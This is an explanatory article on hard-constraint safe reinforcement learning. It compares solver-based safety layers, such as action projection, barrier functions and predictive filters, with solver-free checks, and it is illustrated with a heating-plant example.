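# Hard-constraint safe reinforcement learning without a run-time solver

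## What do hard constraints, model-free learning and solvers mean here?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called the agent, to make decisions in sequence. The agent acts on a system, observes the result, receives a numerical score and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. Engineers have used reinforcement learning in robotics, data-centre cooling and energy management. In many of these settings some actions do damage, and an agent that learns by trial and error will eventually try them unless something stops it. Safe reinforcement learning is the part of the field that deals with this problem.

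The strictest form of safe reinforcement learning imposes hard constraints, conditions that must hold at every step. A common way to enforce them is with a safety layer, software between the agent and the system that lets through, replaces or changes each proposed action. Many safety layers work out the correction by solving an optimisation problem each time the agent acts. In *Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions*, Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues (2022) proposed two methods that they say give hard guarantees "without the need of solving a mathematical program", both during training and when any policy runs afterwards. How far this claim holds depends on how its terms are defined.

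### Learning by trial and error

A small heating plant with a gas boiler and a combined heat and power (CHP) unit can illustrate these terms. The boiler is either off or gives 0.2 to 2.0 megawatts (MW) of heat. The CHP unit, which burns gas to make both electricity and useful heat, is either off or gives 0.5 to 1.0 MW of heat. These ranges come from a plant simulated by Ceusters and colleagues, which also had a heat pump, a hot-water store, a battery, a wind turbine and solar panels.

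The state is the information the agent uses to choose an action. In the full simulation it included the demand for heat and electricity, the electricity price, the charge in the two stores, the hour and the day of the week. The action is what the agent sets, and here it set one output level for each unit every fifteen simulated minutes. The agent receives a reward after each action, a number that here fell as energy costs rose and as heat supply differed more from demand. A policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. It may give a single action or probabilities over several.

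In Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent's goal is to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. Later rewards usually count for less, so the sum is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

To find good actions, the agent has to try some whose value it does not yet know. This is called exploration, while using what it has already learned is called exploitation. A simple scheme takes the action that currently looks best with probability 1 − ε and a random one with probability ε. Every action, including the bad ones, then has a probability of at least ε divided by the number of actions. If ε is 0.1 and one of ten actions is always unsafe, the agent takes that action at least 1% of the time.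 With fifteen-minute steps there are 672 decisions in a week, so this means about seven unsafe actions a week. For continuous actions, such as a power setting in megawatts, the learning algorithm that Ceusters and colleagues used adds random noise to the policy's output, which has much the same effect.

So far the agent learns online: it acts, collects the results and improves the policy it is acting with. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns only from a fixed dataset of states, actions, rewards and next states, recorded while someone else operated the system. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that the older term "batch" learning is ambiguous, because some batch methods collect new data between rounds. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends offline learning where exploration is expensive, slow, dangerous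 or unethical, and adds that safety then depends on how well the dataset covers the situations that matter. Offline training removes the danger of exploring, but it doesn't establish what the finished policy will do on the real plant in states that the dataset barely covers.

### One constraint and one failed check

Suppose the plant faces a heat demand of 1.2 MW and supply must stay within 15% of demand, so between 1.02 and 1.38 MW. Ceusters and colleagues also used 15%, but of total demand over their evaluation period. This example uses current demand to keep the arithmetic simple.

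A constraint function is a function of state and action that shows whether, or by how much, the action breaks the constraint. For the plant it can be

c = |boiler heat + CHP heat − demand| − 0.15 × demand,

and the action satisfies the constraint when c is zero or less. The agent proposes 1.5 MW from the boiler and 0.8 MW from the CHP unit. Either setting is within the range of its unit. Together they give 2.3 MW, which is 1.1 MW too much, and c = 1.1 − 0.18 = 0.92. The proposal fails the safety check by 0.92 MW.

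The feasible action set contains all the actions that would have passed. With the CHP unit off, the boiler can run anywhere from 1.02 to 1.38 MW. With both units on, any pair of permitted settings is feasible if the total is within the band, for instance 0.7 MW from the boiler and 0.5 MW from the CHP unit. The CHP unit cannot reach the band alone because its maximum output is 1.0 MW. The set has two separate pieces because the CHP unit has no setting between off and 0.5 MW.

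Some limits do not need a separate check. Ceusters and colleagues built the minimum and maximum outputs into the agent's action range, and assumed the grid connection was large enough to keep electricity always in balance. They therefore only had to test the heat balance at each step.

### What "model-free" covers

In this field, a model describes how likely each next state is, given the current state and action. Model-based methods learn or receive a model and use it to plan, while model-free methods improve the policy directly from experience without one. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) call an algorithm model-free if it neither learns nor uses a model of the dynamics to optimise the policy.

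The definition of model-free applies only to the learner. A model-free learner can still sit behind a safety layer that uses prior knowledge, and it needs one for hard guarantees, because an agent that knows nothing about an action can discover that it is unsafe only by taking it. Krasowski and colleagues note that the methods in their survey use model-free learning algorithms but get their guarantees from knowledge of the system.

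To evaluate c for the heating plant, the safety layer must predict how much heat each unit will deliver at a given control setting. That relation is not simple for a heat pump or a storage tank, so Ceusters and colleagues fitted it to historical data with a random forest, a standard statistical learning method. They call their approach model-free, and it meets the definition above because the agent sees only the results of checking its actions against the fitted functions, not the functions themselves. But the approach still requires a partial model of the plant, so the label should not be taken to mean that it works on a system about which nothing is known.

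### Soft, chance and hard constraints

The check above concerns one step. Over a long run, a designer can ask for more or less than a pass every time. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, distinguish three levels of safety: soft constraints, which encourage compliance; chance constraints, which hold with a stated probability; and hard constraints, which always hold. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, split the field more finely into seven formulations. For the heating plant, let v be 1 at a step where supply leaves the band and 0 where it does not. The main options are then:

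| Constraint | Condition | A week of 672 steps may contain |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, by penalty | Subtract a cost from the reward whenever v = 1 | Any number of violations |
| Soft, by expected total | The expected sum of v is at most d | d violations on average, more in a bad week |
| Chance, per step | v = 0 with probability at least p at each step | 672 × (1 − p) violations on average |
| Chance, per run | The probability that v = 1 at any step is at most δ | No violation, except in a fraction δ of weeks |
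| Hard | v = 0 at every step | No violation |

A constrained Markov decision process adds safety costs to a Markov decision process and usually limits their expected total. Wachi and colleagues attribute the popularity of this limit to its convenience. The total cost has the same mathematical structure as the total reward, so a learner can combine the two into one sum and reuse ordinary algorithms. The limit is a weak safety guarantee because it constrains only the average. An expected limit of five violations a week allows a policy to miss the band five times every week, or to run perfectly in 99 weeks out of 100 and leave the building cold for 500 steps in the remaining one. Brunke and colleagues therefore place this kind of limit at their lowest safety level, alongside penalties.

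This formulation is still appropriate where some expenditure is acceptable. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, give battery consumption and mechanical wear as examples. They object to using it for collisions, because no collision is acceptable. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the difference with mobile robots, where a soft constraint limits the number of crashes per run and a hard constraint requires that the robot never hit a pedestrian.

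A chance constraint on each step can still allow many violations over time. If supply stays in the band with probability 0.99 at each step, the plant averages nearly seven violations a week. If the steps were independent, only about one week in a thousand would have none. A chance constraint on the whole run avoids this by limiting the probability of any violation during the run. One way to meet it is to set a small enough limit on the expected number of violations. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is about humanoid and flying robots, does this by assigning a value of 1 − δ/(T+1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T+1) to each safe step, where T+1 is the number of steps, and requiring the expected total to be zero or less. Without discounting, the values sum to the number of unsafe steps minus δ, so the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ. The probability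 of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed that expected number, so it is also at most δ. A policy can meet the chance constraint but fail the limit on the expected total if its rare bad runs contain many violations each.

Requiring the expected total cost to be zero makes the constraint hard, because costs are never negative and any violation with positive probability would raise the total above zero. Wagner and colleagues train towards this target and call their problem hard-constrained, but they are concerned with the final policy. They assume that training happens in simulation or another controlled setting where violations do no harm, and they do not address safe exploration. Krasowski and colleagues, like Ceusters and colleagues, also require that no violations occur during training, even when the agent takes its first random actions. This is what "hard" means for a safety layer, and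 it is much more demanding because the guarantee cannot depend on anything the agent has learned.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a collision in autonomous driving or a breached voltage limit in a power network. It recommends soft constraints in simulation or where the system can recover from a small overshoot. One system can also have both kinds of constraint. The boiler physically cannot exceed 2.0 MW, but many buildings would tolerate 15 minutes of slightly low heat.

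### Mathematical programs and the solver-free test

A mathematical program is an optimisation problem written in a standard form. *Solving Mathematical Programs*, a page of AIMMS's optimisation software documentation, lists its parts as unknowns to determine, constraints they must satisfy and, optionally, an objective to minimise or maximise. The user describes the problem in these terms, and an algorithm called a solver finds values for the unknowns, usually by successive improvement.

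The heating plant gives an example of each type of problem. If both units must run and the cost of gas is proportional to output, meeting demand at the lowest cost is a linear program, because the objective and all constraints are linear. Finding the permitted settings with the smallest squared distance from the agent's proposal is a quadratic program, because the constraints are still linear but the objective contains squares. If the units may also switch off, each needs an extra unknown that can only be 0 or 1. For the boiler, this unknown is g, and its heat must lie between 0.2g and 2.0g, so the boiler is off when g = 0 and has its normal range when g = 1. Problems in which some unknowns must be whole numbers are called mixed-integer programs. A safety layer that looks for the closest safe action in this plant has to solve a mixed-integer quadratic program.

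The on/off choice makes the problem harder to solve. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* separates easy problems from hard ones by whether they are convex. A set of actions is convex if every point on the straight line between two members is also a member. Linear programs and nearest-point quadratic programs are convex, and solvers handle them reliably, sometimes in milliseconds. The plant's feasible set is not convex. Running the boiler alone at 1.2 MW is safe, and so is running the boiler at 0.7 MW with the CHP unit at 0.5 MW, but halfway between them the CHP unit would have to run at 0.25 MW, which it cannot do. A solver could check all four on/off combinations of two units, but twenty units have more than a million. The NEOS Guide's *Basic Concepts* classifies the general mixed-integer problem as NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case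 in a time that grows only polynomially with its size.

A safety layer counts as solver-free if each step at run time needs only function evaluations, a table lookup, a simulation or a formula. The layer can still use a table that took days of optimisation to fill beforehand. Training the agent is also a long optimisation, but it does not count against the layer because it adjusts the policy and enforces no constraint.

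The test also doesn't depend on whether the task can be written as a mathematical program. AIMMS's definition makes the objective optional, so "find any action that passes the check" already counts as a mathematical program, yet an agent can attempt it by drawing actions at random and checking each, which takes only function evaluations. Some optimisation problems also have a closed-form answer. If the boiler ran alone and the agent proposed 1.5 MW, the closest safe setting would be the top of the band, 1.38 MW, which a single comparison finds. With both units running, checking the proposal of 1.5 and 0.8 MW still takes only a few arithmetic operations, but the proposal fails and the check doesn't provide a replacement action.

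## What does a solver do in a safety layer, and what does it cost?

When a proposal fails the safety check, the safety layer still has to send some action to the plant. Action projection sends the safe action closest to the proposal. If a is the proposal, s the state and x the unknown action, the layer must

minimise ‖x − a‖² subject to cᵢ(s, x) ≤ 0 for every constraint function cᵢ.

Here ‖x − a‖² is the squared distance between x and a, the sum of the squared differences between their settings. A proposal that passes the check is its own closest safe action, so the layer does not change it.

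### The closest safe setting for the heating plant

The agent proposed 1.5 MW from the boiler and 0.8 MW from the CHP unit, which together were 0.92 MW above the permitted band. If the units had no minimum output, the smallest change would take 0.46 MW from each, leaving the boiler at 1.04 MW and the CHP unit at 0.34 MW. But the CHP unit cannot run below 0.5 MW, and raising it to that minimum brings the total to 1.54 MW, which is above the band again. The layer has to handle the constraints together because fixing one breaks another.

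It also has to decide which units run. With two units there are four cases:

| Boiler | CHP unit | Closest permitted settings (boiler, CHP) | Distance from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0.88 MW, 0.5 MW | 0.69 MW |
| On | Off | 1.38 MW, 0 MW | 0.81 MW |
| Off | On | None, since the CHP unit stops at 1.0 MW | – |
| Off | Off | None | – |

The closest safe action is 0.88 MW from the boiler and 0.5 MW from the CHP unit. Each row is a small quadratic program. Mixed-integer solvers can rule out groups of these cases without solving each one, but in the worst case still have to examine nearly all of them.

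The on/off choice also makes the correction jump. If the agent had proposed 0.60 MW from the CHP unit instead of 0.80 MW, the closest safe action would have been to switch that unit off and run the boiler at 1.38 MW. The jump occurs at a proposal of 0.62 MW. Projection onto a convex set has no such jumps, because nearby proposals have nearby projections.

### OptLayer

Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, put a quadratic program behind a neural network that controlled a robot arm with six joints. The action was the change in each joint angle over the next tenth of a second. They wrote every limit as a linear inequality in that change. A speed limit caps the size of the step, a position limit caps it at the room the joint has left, and a torque limit follows from the arm's equations of motion. For collisions, they limited how fast the distance d to an obstacle may shrink,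 to

ξ (d − d_min) / (d_on − d_min),

where d_on is the distance at which the constraint switches on, d_min is the smallest acceptable distance and ξ is a positive constant. At d_min the arm may come no closer, and below it the arm must move away. In total there were 36 joint constraints and 20 collision constraints.

The solver used an interior-point method, which starts from a rough solution and improves it by solving a system of linear equations each round. About five rounds were usually enough, but Pham and colleagues fixed the number at ten, based on experience rather than a proof. The layer added 4 milliseconds to a simulation step that otherwise took 60.

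Agents trained for 7,000 simulated episodes to reach a target near an obstacle. The agent without the layer learned to reach the target but not to avoid collisions, although each collision reduced its reward by 100 points. The agents with OptLayer never collided. A real arm then learned a simpler reaching task from scratch in six hours without touching a cake placed beside it. An earlier experiment with a simulated two-joint arm shows why a penalty alone is a poor substitute for the layer. With a penalty of 20 per collision, the agent never learned to avoid the obstacle, and with 1,000 it mostly stayed near its starting position.

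### Control barrier functions

OptLayer's collision rule slows the arm as it approaches an obstacle. A control barrier function generalises this idea. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The constraint limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh, with α greater than 0.

The closer the system is to the edge, the slower it may approach, and at the edge h may not fall at all. (More general versions replace αh with another increasing function of h.)

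Suppose the heating plant's hot-water store has room, h, for another 0.4 megawatt-hours (MWh). h shrinks at a rate equal to heat supply minus demand. With α equal to 1 per hour, the surplus may be at most 0.4 MW, so the two units may together supply up to 1.6 MW when demand is 1.2 MW. After fifteen minutes at that level, 0.3 MWh of room remains and the permitted surplus falls to 0.3 MW. Because the permitted surplus shrinks with the remaining room, the store never overflows.

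This constraint is linear in the action, since it only limits the sum of two settings. Krasowski and colleagues explain that for this to hold in general, the system must be control-affine, meaning that its rate of change is a term that depends only on the state plus a term proportional to the action. Each barrier function then adds one linear inequality, and finding the closest safe action is a quadratic program. Finding h is the difficult part, especially when obstacles move, because every safe state must have at least one permitted action that satisfies the inequality.

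Robots need a further step because a motor changes a joint's speed first and its position only later. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, therefore limit each joint's acceleration to at most

−λ × speed + (λ² / 4ζ²) × distance to the limit,

with constants λ > 0 and ζ ≥ 1. For a joint that moves quickly towards a nearby limit this number is negative, which forces the joint to brake.

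### The predictive safety filter

A barrier function condenses the future into a condition on the present step. The predictive safety filter, which Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) proposed in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, computes the future explicitly. The designer supplies a model of the system and a terminal set, a region in which some known controller keeps the system safe indefinitely. The filter then works as follows:

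1. From the current state, it searches for a sequence of N actions whose predicted states all satisfy the constraints and whose last state lies in the terminal set.
2. Among such sequences, it selects the one whose first action is closest to the agent's proposal, and applies that first action only.
3. At the next step it starts again with the new state and the new proposal.
4. If no such sequence exists, it follows the remainder of the last successful plan. When that plan runs out, the system is in the terminal set and the known controller takes over.

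In the fourth step, Wabersich and Zeilinger solve the problem again with a shorter plan, but the rest of the old plan is always a valid solution. If the model is exact, replaying the stored actions would therefore also be safe, even if the solver runs out of time.

In one test of the filter, a simulated pendulum had to swing from hanging down to upright at 180° without passing 185°. The terminal set contained slow movements within 30° of the hanging position, where the safe controller applied no torque. With plans of 20 steps, the agent learned the task in eight episodes, or about 30 seconds, without breaking the limits. The same learning policy broke them when it ran without the filter.

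The model in this experiment came from data and was not exact. In such cases, the filter tightens the constraints further for each later step of the plan, and it guarantees a chance constraint on the whole run rather than a hard constraint.

### What the solver costs

The most familiar objection to a run-time solver is that it takes time, and the worst-case time matters more than the average. *Time-Certified and Efficient NMPC via Koopman Operator* (2026) deals with model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead much as the predictive filter does. It treats keeping the worst-case time below the interval between decisions as more critical than a low average time. An engineer can count in advance the operations needed to evaluate a formula or solve a system of linear equations. An iterative solver runs until its answer is good enough, and the number of iterations depends on the state.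 *A Quadratic Programming Algorithm with O(n^3) Time Complexity* (2025) draws this contrast and argues that real-time systems need a certificate that the solver will finish on time.

Such certificates exist, with restrictions. *A Time-certified Predictor-corrector IPM Algorithm for Box-QP* (Wu, Che and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound on the number of rounds that grows with the square root of the number of unknowns, and its algorithm runs five times as fast as the group's earlier certified one. It applies to box constraints, in which each unknown has its own upper and lower limit. The heating plant's limit on total heat is not a box constraint. *On Real-Time Feasibility of High-Rate MPC using an Active-Set Method on Nano-Quadcopters* (2026) instead measures the worst case on the actual computer. It divides the possible states into regions, times the solver on selected states from them and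 takes the longest time. The researchers had to relax some of the assumptions behind the formal certificate because of the drone's operating system.

A solver also restricts how an engineer may write the constraints. OptLayer needs them to be linear in the action. Barrier functions must be differentiable, and the resulting problem is a quadratic program only if the system is control-affine. Ceusters and colleagues predict heat with a random forest, which fits none of these forms because its output changes in steps. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so a solver that relies on derivatives has no direction to follow. A safety check can still use the random forest because it needs only the predicted value.

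Sometimes the problem has no solution because the constraints contradict each other. Krasowski and colleagues point out that this must never happen if the guarantee is to be hard, but on robots it does. Muraccioli and colleagues simulated a walking humanoid on uneven ground and found their quadratic program infeasible about 5% of the time in one version and 11% in another. They tried braking all joints until a solution existed again, and they tried passing on the agent's own command with only the motor torques capped. Both responses give up the formal guarantee. The backup in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) has the same weakness, since it respects the drone's acceleration limits but may let the drone hit an obstacle.

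Another response is to soften the constraints so that a solution always exists. *ElastiQP* (Morton, Arrizabalaga and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to the objective for each unit of violation. If the penalty is large enough, the softened problem has the same solution as the hard problem whenever the hard problem has one. In a humanoid control problem where one constraint was made impossible to satisfy, ElastiQP violated only that constraint, whereas two solvers with squared penalties violated 28 and 29 constraints. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) uses a softened problem to steer the system back to states in which the original filter works. In all of these cases, the constraint is hard only as long as no conflict occurs.

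A solver can be slow to discover that a problem has no solution. In the benchmarks of Morton and colleagues, the existing solver ProxQP took 0.08 ms on average to solve a humanoid problem when it started from the previous step's solution. With the same kind of start, it took more than 90 ms to report failure on an unsolvable problem, in a control loop with a budget of 1 ms. When it started from scratch, it reported the failure in only 0.8 ms. A test of ordinary operation would have missed this delay.

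If no safe action exists, every action that a solver-free layer proposes will fail the safety check, however the layer generates its proposals. A solver for convex problems can at least prove that the feasible set is empty, which repeated failed checks cannot do when actions are continuous.

Finally, the solver's work grows with the number of actions. ElastiQP took 1.3 microseconds for an arm with six joints, 3.7 for two such arms and 45 for a humanoid with 28 joints, so about five times as many joints took 35 times as long. Planning ahead multiplies the unknowns, since a plan of 20 steps contains 20 actions. The number of on/off combinations grows faster still. Difficult constraints can also force a designer to accept a less accurate answer. *μMPC* (2026) controls a simulated four-legged robot with a solver that needs at most 150 rounds when only the motors have limits. With obstacles, it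 allows 750 rounds and, to keep up with the robot, an error tolerance five times as large. Tolerance matters for action projection because the corrected action normally lies exactly on the edge of the feasible set. The settings of 0.88 and 0.5 MW add up to 1.38 MW, the top of the band, so a small numerical error in the wrong direction breaks the constraint. A designer can prevent this by giving the solver a slightly narrower band.

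### Why keep the solver?

The main attraction of action projection is that it changes the agent's action as little as possible. In the heating plant it keeps both units running, as the agent intended, while a fallback policy might shut the CHP unit down. When Muraccioli and colleagues ran a robot arm in conditions where no constraint was at risk of being violated, the filter changed its path by no more than the arm's normal variation between repetitions. But the benefit of staying close to the agent's action depends on how distance is measured. The formula treats a 0.3 MW change in the boiler the same as a 0.3 MW change in the CHP unit, although their costs may be very different. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (Morton, Mohnot and Pavone, 2026) therefore weights the distance by task, so that corrections disturb the forces under the robot's feet as little as possible.

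Equality constraints are a stronger reason to use a solver. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists the balance of power at each point of a network among the typical hard constraints. If the heating plant had to supply exactly 1.2 MW, CHP and boiler settings drawn at random from their continuous ranges would have zero probability of meeting that total. A solver handles the equation directly. Without one, an engineer could let the agent choose the CHP output and set the boiler to supply the rest, but this becomes harder when many nonlinear equations share the same unknowns.

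Solvers can also handle many constraints at once. In the heating plant example, repairing the total can push a unit below its minimum, and a humanoid has hundreds of limits that interact in this way. Morton, Mohnot and Pavone enforced more than 300 constraints.

Speed is a weaker objection to solvers than it used to be, because by 2026 several groups had run safety layers with solvers on real robots. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes one of the fastest, on a humanoid of about 100 kg. The safety layer in *Shield-Loco* (2026) plans several footsteps ahead for a four-legged robot and is much slower.

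| Robot | What the solver handles | Speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOCABI humanoid, 33 joints | Barrier-function quadratic program | Solved 2,000 times a second | *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control* |
| Unitree G1 humanoid | Barrier-function quadratic program, over 300 constraints | At least 1,000 times a second on a desktop computer, over 50 on small devices | Morton and colleagues |
| Unitree H1 humanoid, 19 joints | Barrier-function quadratic program | 400 times a second, 0.35 ms per cycle on average | Muraccioli and colleagues |
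| Unitree Go2, four legs | Plan of 6 to 8 steps | 200 to 400 ms per plan on an external computer | *Shield-Loco* |

The first three rows cover one-step quadratic programs, the easiest kind. In the last row, the walking policy ran 50 times a second, so it took 10 to 20 steps between plans. The heating plant decides every fifteen minutes, which would leave ample time to solve any of these problems. For the plant, the on/off choices and the random forest are much bigger obstacles to using a solver than solving time is.

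These fast layers greatly reduced violations but did not enforce hard constraints. Muraccioli and colleagues cut violations on the real H1 from 10.04 to 0.80 per second, and no violations remained in simulation, where the model matched the robot. Morton, Mohnot and Pavone softened their constraints so that the solver would always return an answer. Their filters before and after the learned policy cut the share of simulated frames in which the robot's arms came too close to each other from about 38% to 0.02% for one policy and to zero for another. Their one-step filter also cannot choose between bending forwards and backwards under a low obstacle, although only bending forwards keeps the robot on its feet. A faster solver would not help, because the consequences appear only several steps later.

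## What must be known in advance for a hard guarantee?

A safety layer can enforce a hard constraint only if its designer can already distinguish enough safe actions from unsafe ones. Krasowski and colleagues specify what this knowledge must include. Their guarantee applies to layers with and without a solver because it depends on which actions reach the system, not on how the layer finds them.

### The guarantee and its proof

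Krasowski and colleagues write the safety check as a function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the designer's method verifies action a as safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. A verified safe state satisfies the constraints and has at least one verified safe action, meaning an action with φ(s, a) = 1.

The value φ(s, a) = 1 is allowed only if every state that can follow

- satisfies all constraints, and
- has at least one verified safe action of its own.

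If a constraint concerns the action itself, as the heat balance does, the action must satisfy it too.

Now let the system start in a verified safe state, and let the safety layer send it only verified safe actions. A proof by induction shows that the system never breaks a constraint:

1. The starting state satisfies the constraints and has a verified safe action, by assumption.
2. Suppose the same is true of the state at step t. The layer sends a verified safe action. Whichever state follows, it satisfies the constraints and has a verified safe action, because φ equals 1 only for actions with this property.
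3. The same argument then applies to step t + 1, and so to every later step.

If a run has a fixed length, its last state needs no verified safe action, since nothing follows it.

The proof assumes nothing about the agent, so the guarantee is policy-independent: it holds whatever actions the agent proposes. It does rest on four premises about the system and the check:

1. The system starts in a verified safe state.
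2. The check never passes an unsafe action. It may reject safe ones, which costs performance but not safety.
3. Every state that the system can reach has a verified safe action, and the layer can produce one in time.
4. Disturbances are bounded, and the check allows for all of them.

For the heating plant, whether a safe action exists depends on demand. The two units together can supply nothing, or anything from 0.2 to 3.0 MW. With the 15% band, a safe action exists only if demand is zero or between about 0.17 and 3.53 MW. At a demand of 0.1 MW, every action breaks the constraint, so no safety layer can prevent a violation.

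Krasowski and colleagues conclude that this whole family of methods cannot be applied without a conformant model, whose predictions include everything the real system might do, including under disturbances. Such a model can be much simpler than the system, as long as it errs toward predicting too many outcomes. For a car near a pedestrian, it could include every place the pedestrian could reach in the next second. The agent cannot prevent some violations, such as another driver hitting a stationary car, so designers often weaken the safety requirement to exclude violations that others cause.

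### Why checking the next step can fail

A simple check might test only whether the next state satisfies the constraints, not whether a safe action exists from that state. Suppose a vehicle is 5 m from a wall, moving at 10 m/s, and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop, which is more than the distance left. If the check covers only the next 0.1 seconds, it still allows the vehicle to hold its speed, because the vehicle moves 1 m in that time and is still 4 m from the wall.

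The crash is already unavoidable at 5 m from the wall, since the vehicle would still hit it at about 7 m/s under full braking. The check does not reject holding the speed until less than 1 m remains, and full braking from there only reduces the impact speed to about 9.5 m/s.

The remedy is to check against a control-invariant set, in which every state has some action that keeps the system in the set. For a vehicle with speed v at distance d from the wall, the states with d ≥ v²/10 form such a set. Full braking for t seconds reduces both d and v²/10 by vt − 2.5t², so a vehicle that starts in the set and brakes fully stays in it until it stops.

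The check now passes an action only if the state 0.1 seconds later is still in the set. At 10 m/s, holding the speed passes with 11 m to go, because 10 m remain afterwards, and fails with 10.9 m to go. Full braking passes from every state in the set. The check still predicts only one step, but the set already accounts for the later ones. Krasowski and colleagues used a control-invariant set in their own benchmarks and tested at run time whether all possible next states lay inside it. The alternative is to predict several steps ahead, as the predictive safety filter does.

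The set must also allow for disturbances. If a wet road can reduce the braking to 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s, and the condition becomes d ≥ v²/8. No stopping distance can be guaranteed unless the braking has a lower limit above zero.

*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) uses a general definition of the largest control-invariant set from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory. Let h(s) be positive when state s breaks the constraint. For each policy, take the largest value that h reaches from s onwards, and let V(s) be the smallest of these values over all policies. The set consists of the states with V(s) ≤ 0. For the vehicle, h can be −d, which is positive once the vehicle is past the wall. Then V = v²/10 − d, and at 10 m/s and 5 m it equals 5, because even with the best braking the vehicle would stop 5 m past the wall. Smaller control-invariant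 sets are also safe, but they make the check reject more actions than necessary.

Not every system needs this. In *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) separate problems in which only actions can be unsafe from those in which states can be unsafe too. If only actions can be unsafe, each step can be checked separately. The heating plant is like this as long as its units can switch freely, because today's settings don't affect tomorrow's demand. If the CHP unit had to run for at least an hour once started, switching it on could pass the check but leave the plant with too much heat when demand fell later.

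### What can a learner promise without safety knowledge?

Suppose two plants are identical except that action a is safe in one and breaks a constraint in the other. Until the agent tries a, it observes the same things in both plants, so it behaves the same way in both. If it tries a, it breaks the constraint in one plant, but if it never does, it may miss the best action in the other. An agent with no safety knowledge faces this problem with every action, including its first. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) pointed out that, under random exploration, an agent must visit an undesirable state before it can label it as undesirable.

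Several groups have turned this argument into theorems. Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, assume that every state has a safe action but that the agent does not know which. They add up only the violations, so a safe step cannot cancel an unsafe one. If an agent alternates between 1 above the limit and 1 below it for 100 episodes, the violations add up to 50, although the ordinary sum is zero. Their algorithm keeps the total to roughly H√(dK), where K is the number of episodes, H the number of steps in each and d the number of features that describe a state and action. They prove that the total must grow at least as fast as √(HK) in the worst case. A hundred times as many episodes therefore bring about ten times the total violation, so violations become rarer but do not stop. The algorithm tries doubtful actions early to learn the constraint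 faster, whereas a safety layer avoids them.

A constraint can also be almost-sure, meaning that it must hold with probability one. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min et al., 2021) studies how quickly an agent can find the actions that meet such a constraint. Each action causes damage with some unknown probability μ, and any action with μ above zero is unsafe. The agent tries actions and permanently drops each one the first time it causes damage, so it never drops a safe action. An unsafe action takes 1/μ tries on average to cause damage, so the expected number of times the agent uses unsafe actions is at most the sum of 1/μ over all of them. For three unsafe actions with probabilities of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the bound is 111 expected uses, with at most three damaging events.

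This is a strong result for an agent that starts with no safety knowledge, but it permits damage during training. The agent also can't tell when it has finished, since an action that has caused no damage may just have a very small μ. Castellano and colleagues can calculate how many rounds are enough, with a chosen probability, but only if the designer knows a lower bound on μ for the unsafe actions.

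The search takes longer when damage is delayed. At 10 m/s, a vehicle that has just passed the last point from which it could stop may take about two seconds, or 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, to hit the wall. Castellano and colleagues bound the expected number of samples by a quantity proportional to this delay plus one. Their bound assumes that the agent can sample any state and action at will, which is normally possible only in a simulator.

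Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more general limit. They consider agents whose performance eventually approaches the best possible in every environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, so with probability one, any given event either happens or becomes permanently out of reach. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or so restricted that it could no longer destroy itself. The theorem assumes that the environment never offers near-maximal reward forever. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that every state is reachable from every other, so that the agent can recover from any mistake.

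### How little knowledge is enough?

Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, start with a small set of actions the designer knows to be safe. They state that violation-free learning is impossible without such a set. The designer also supplies a class of candidate constraint functions that contains the true one. The learner discards candidates that are inconsistent with its measurements and takes only actions that satisfy all the remaining candidates, so the set of permitted actions can grow over time.

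How far it grows depends on how much the learner can infer about other actions from the safe ones. Suppose the boiler's casing must stay less than 200 °C warmer than the room, and the designer knows that the difference is proportional to output. One exact measurement of a 60 °C difference at a safe output of 0.5 MW is then enough to calculate the limit, which is 1.67 MW. If the temperature at one output had no relation to the temperature at another, the learner could infer nothing about higher outputs and would have to stay with the settings it began with. Sridharan and Yoo prove that when safe actions provide too little information about the others, no safe algorithm can learn to perform as well as the best safe action. Because measurements are noisy, their algorithm satisfies the constraint only with high probability.

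Shi and colleagues extend this approach to problems with several steps, in which an action can lead to an unsafe state later. Their algorithm, LSVI-NEW, needs to know the following:

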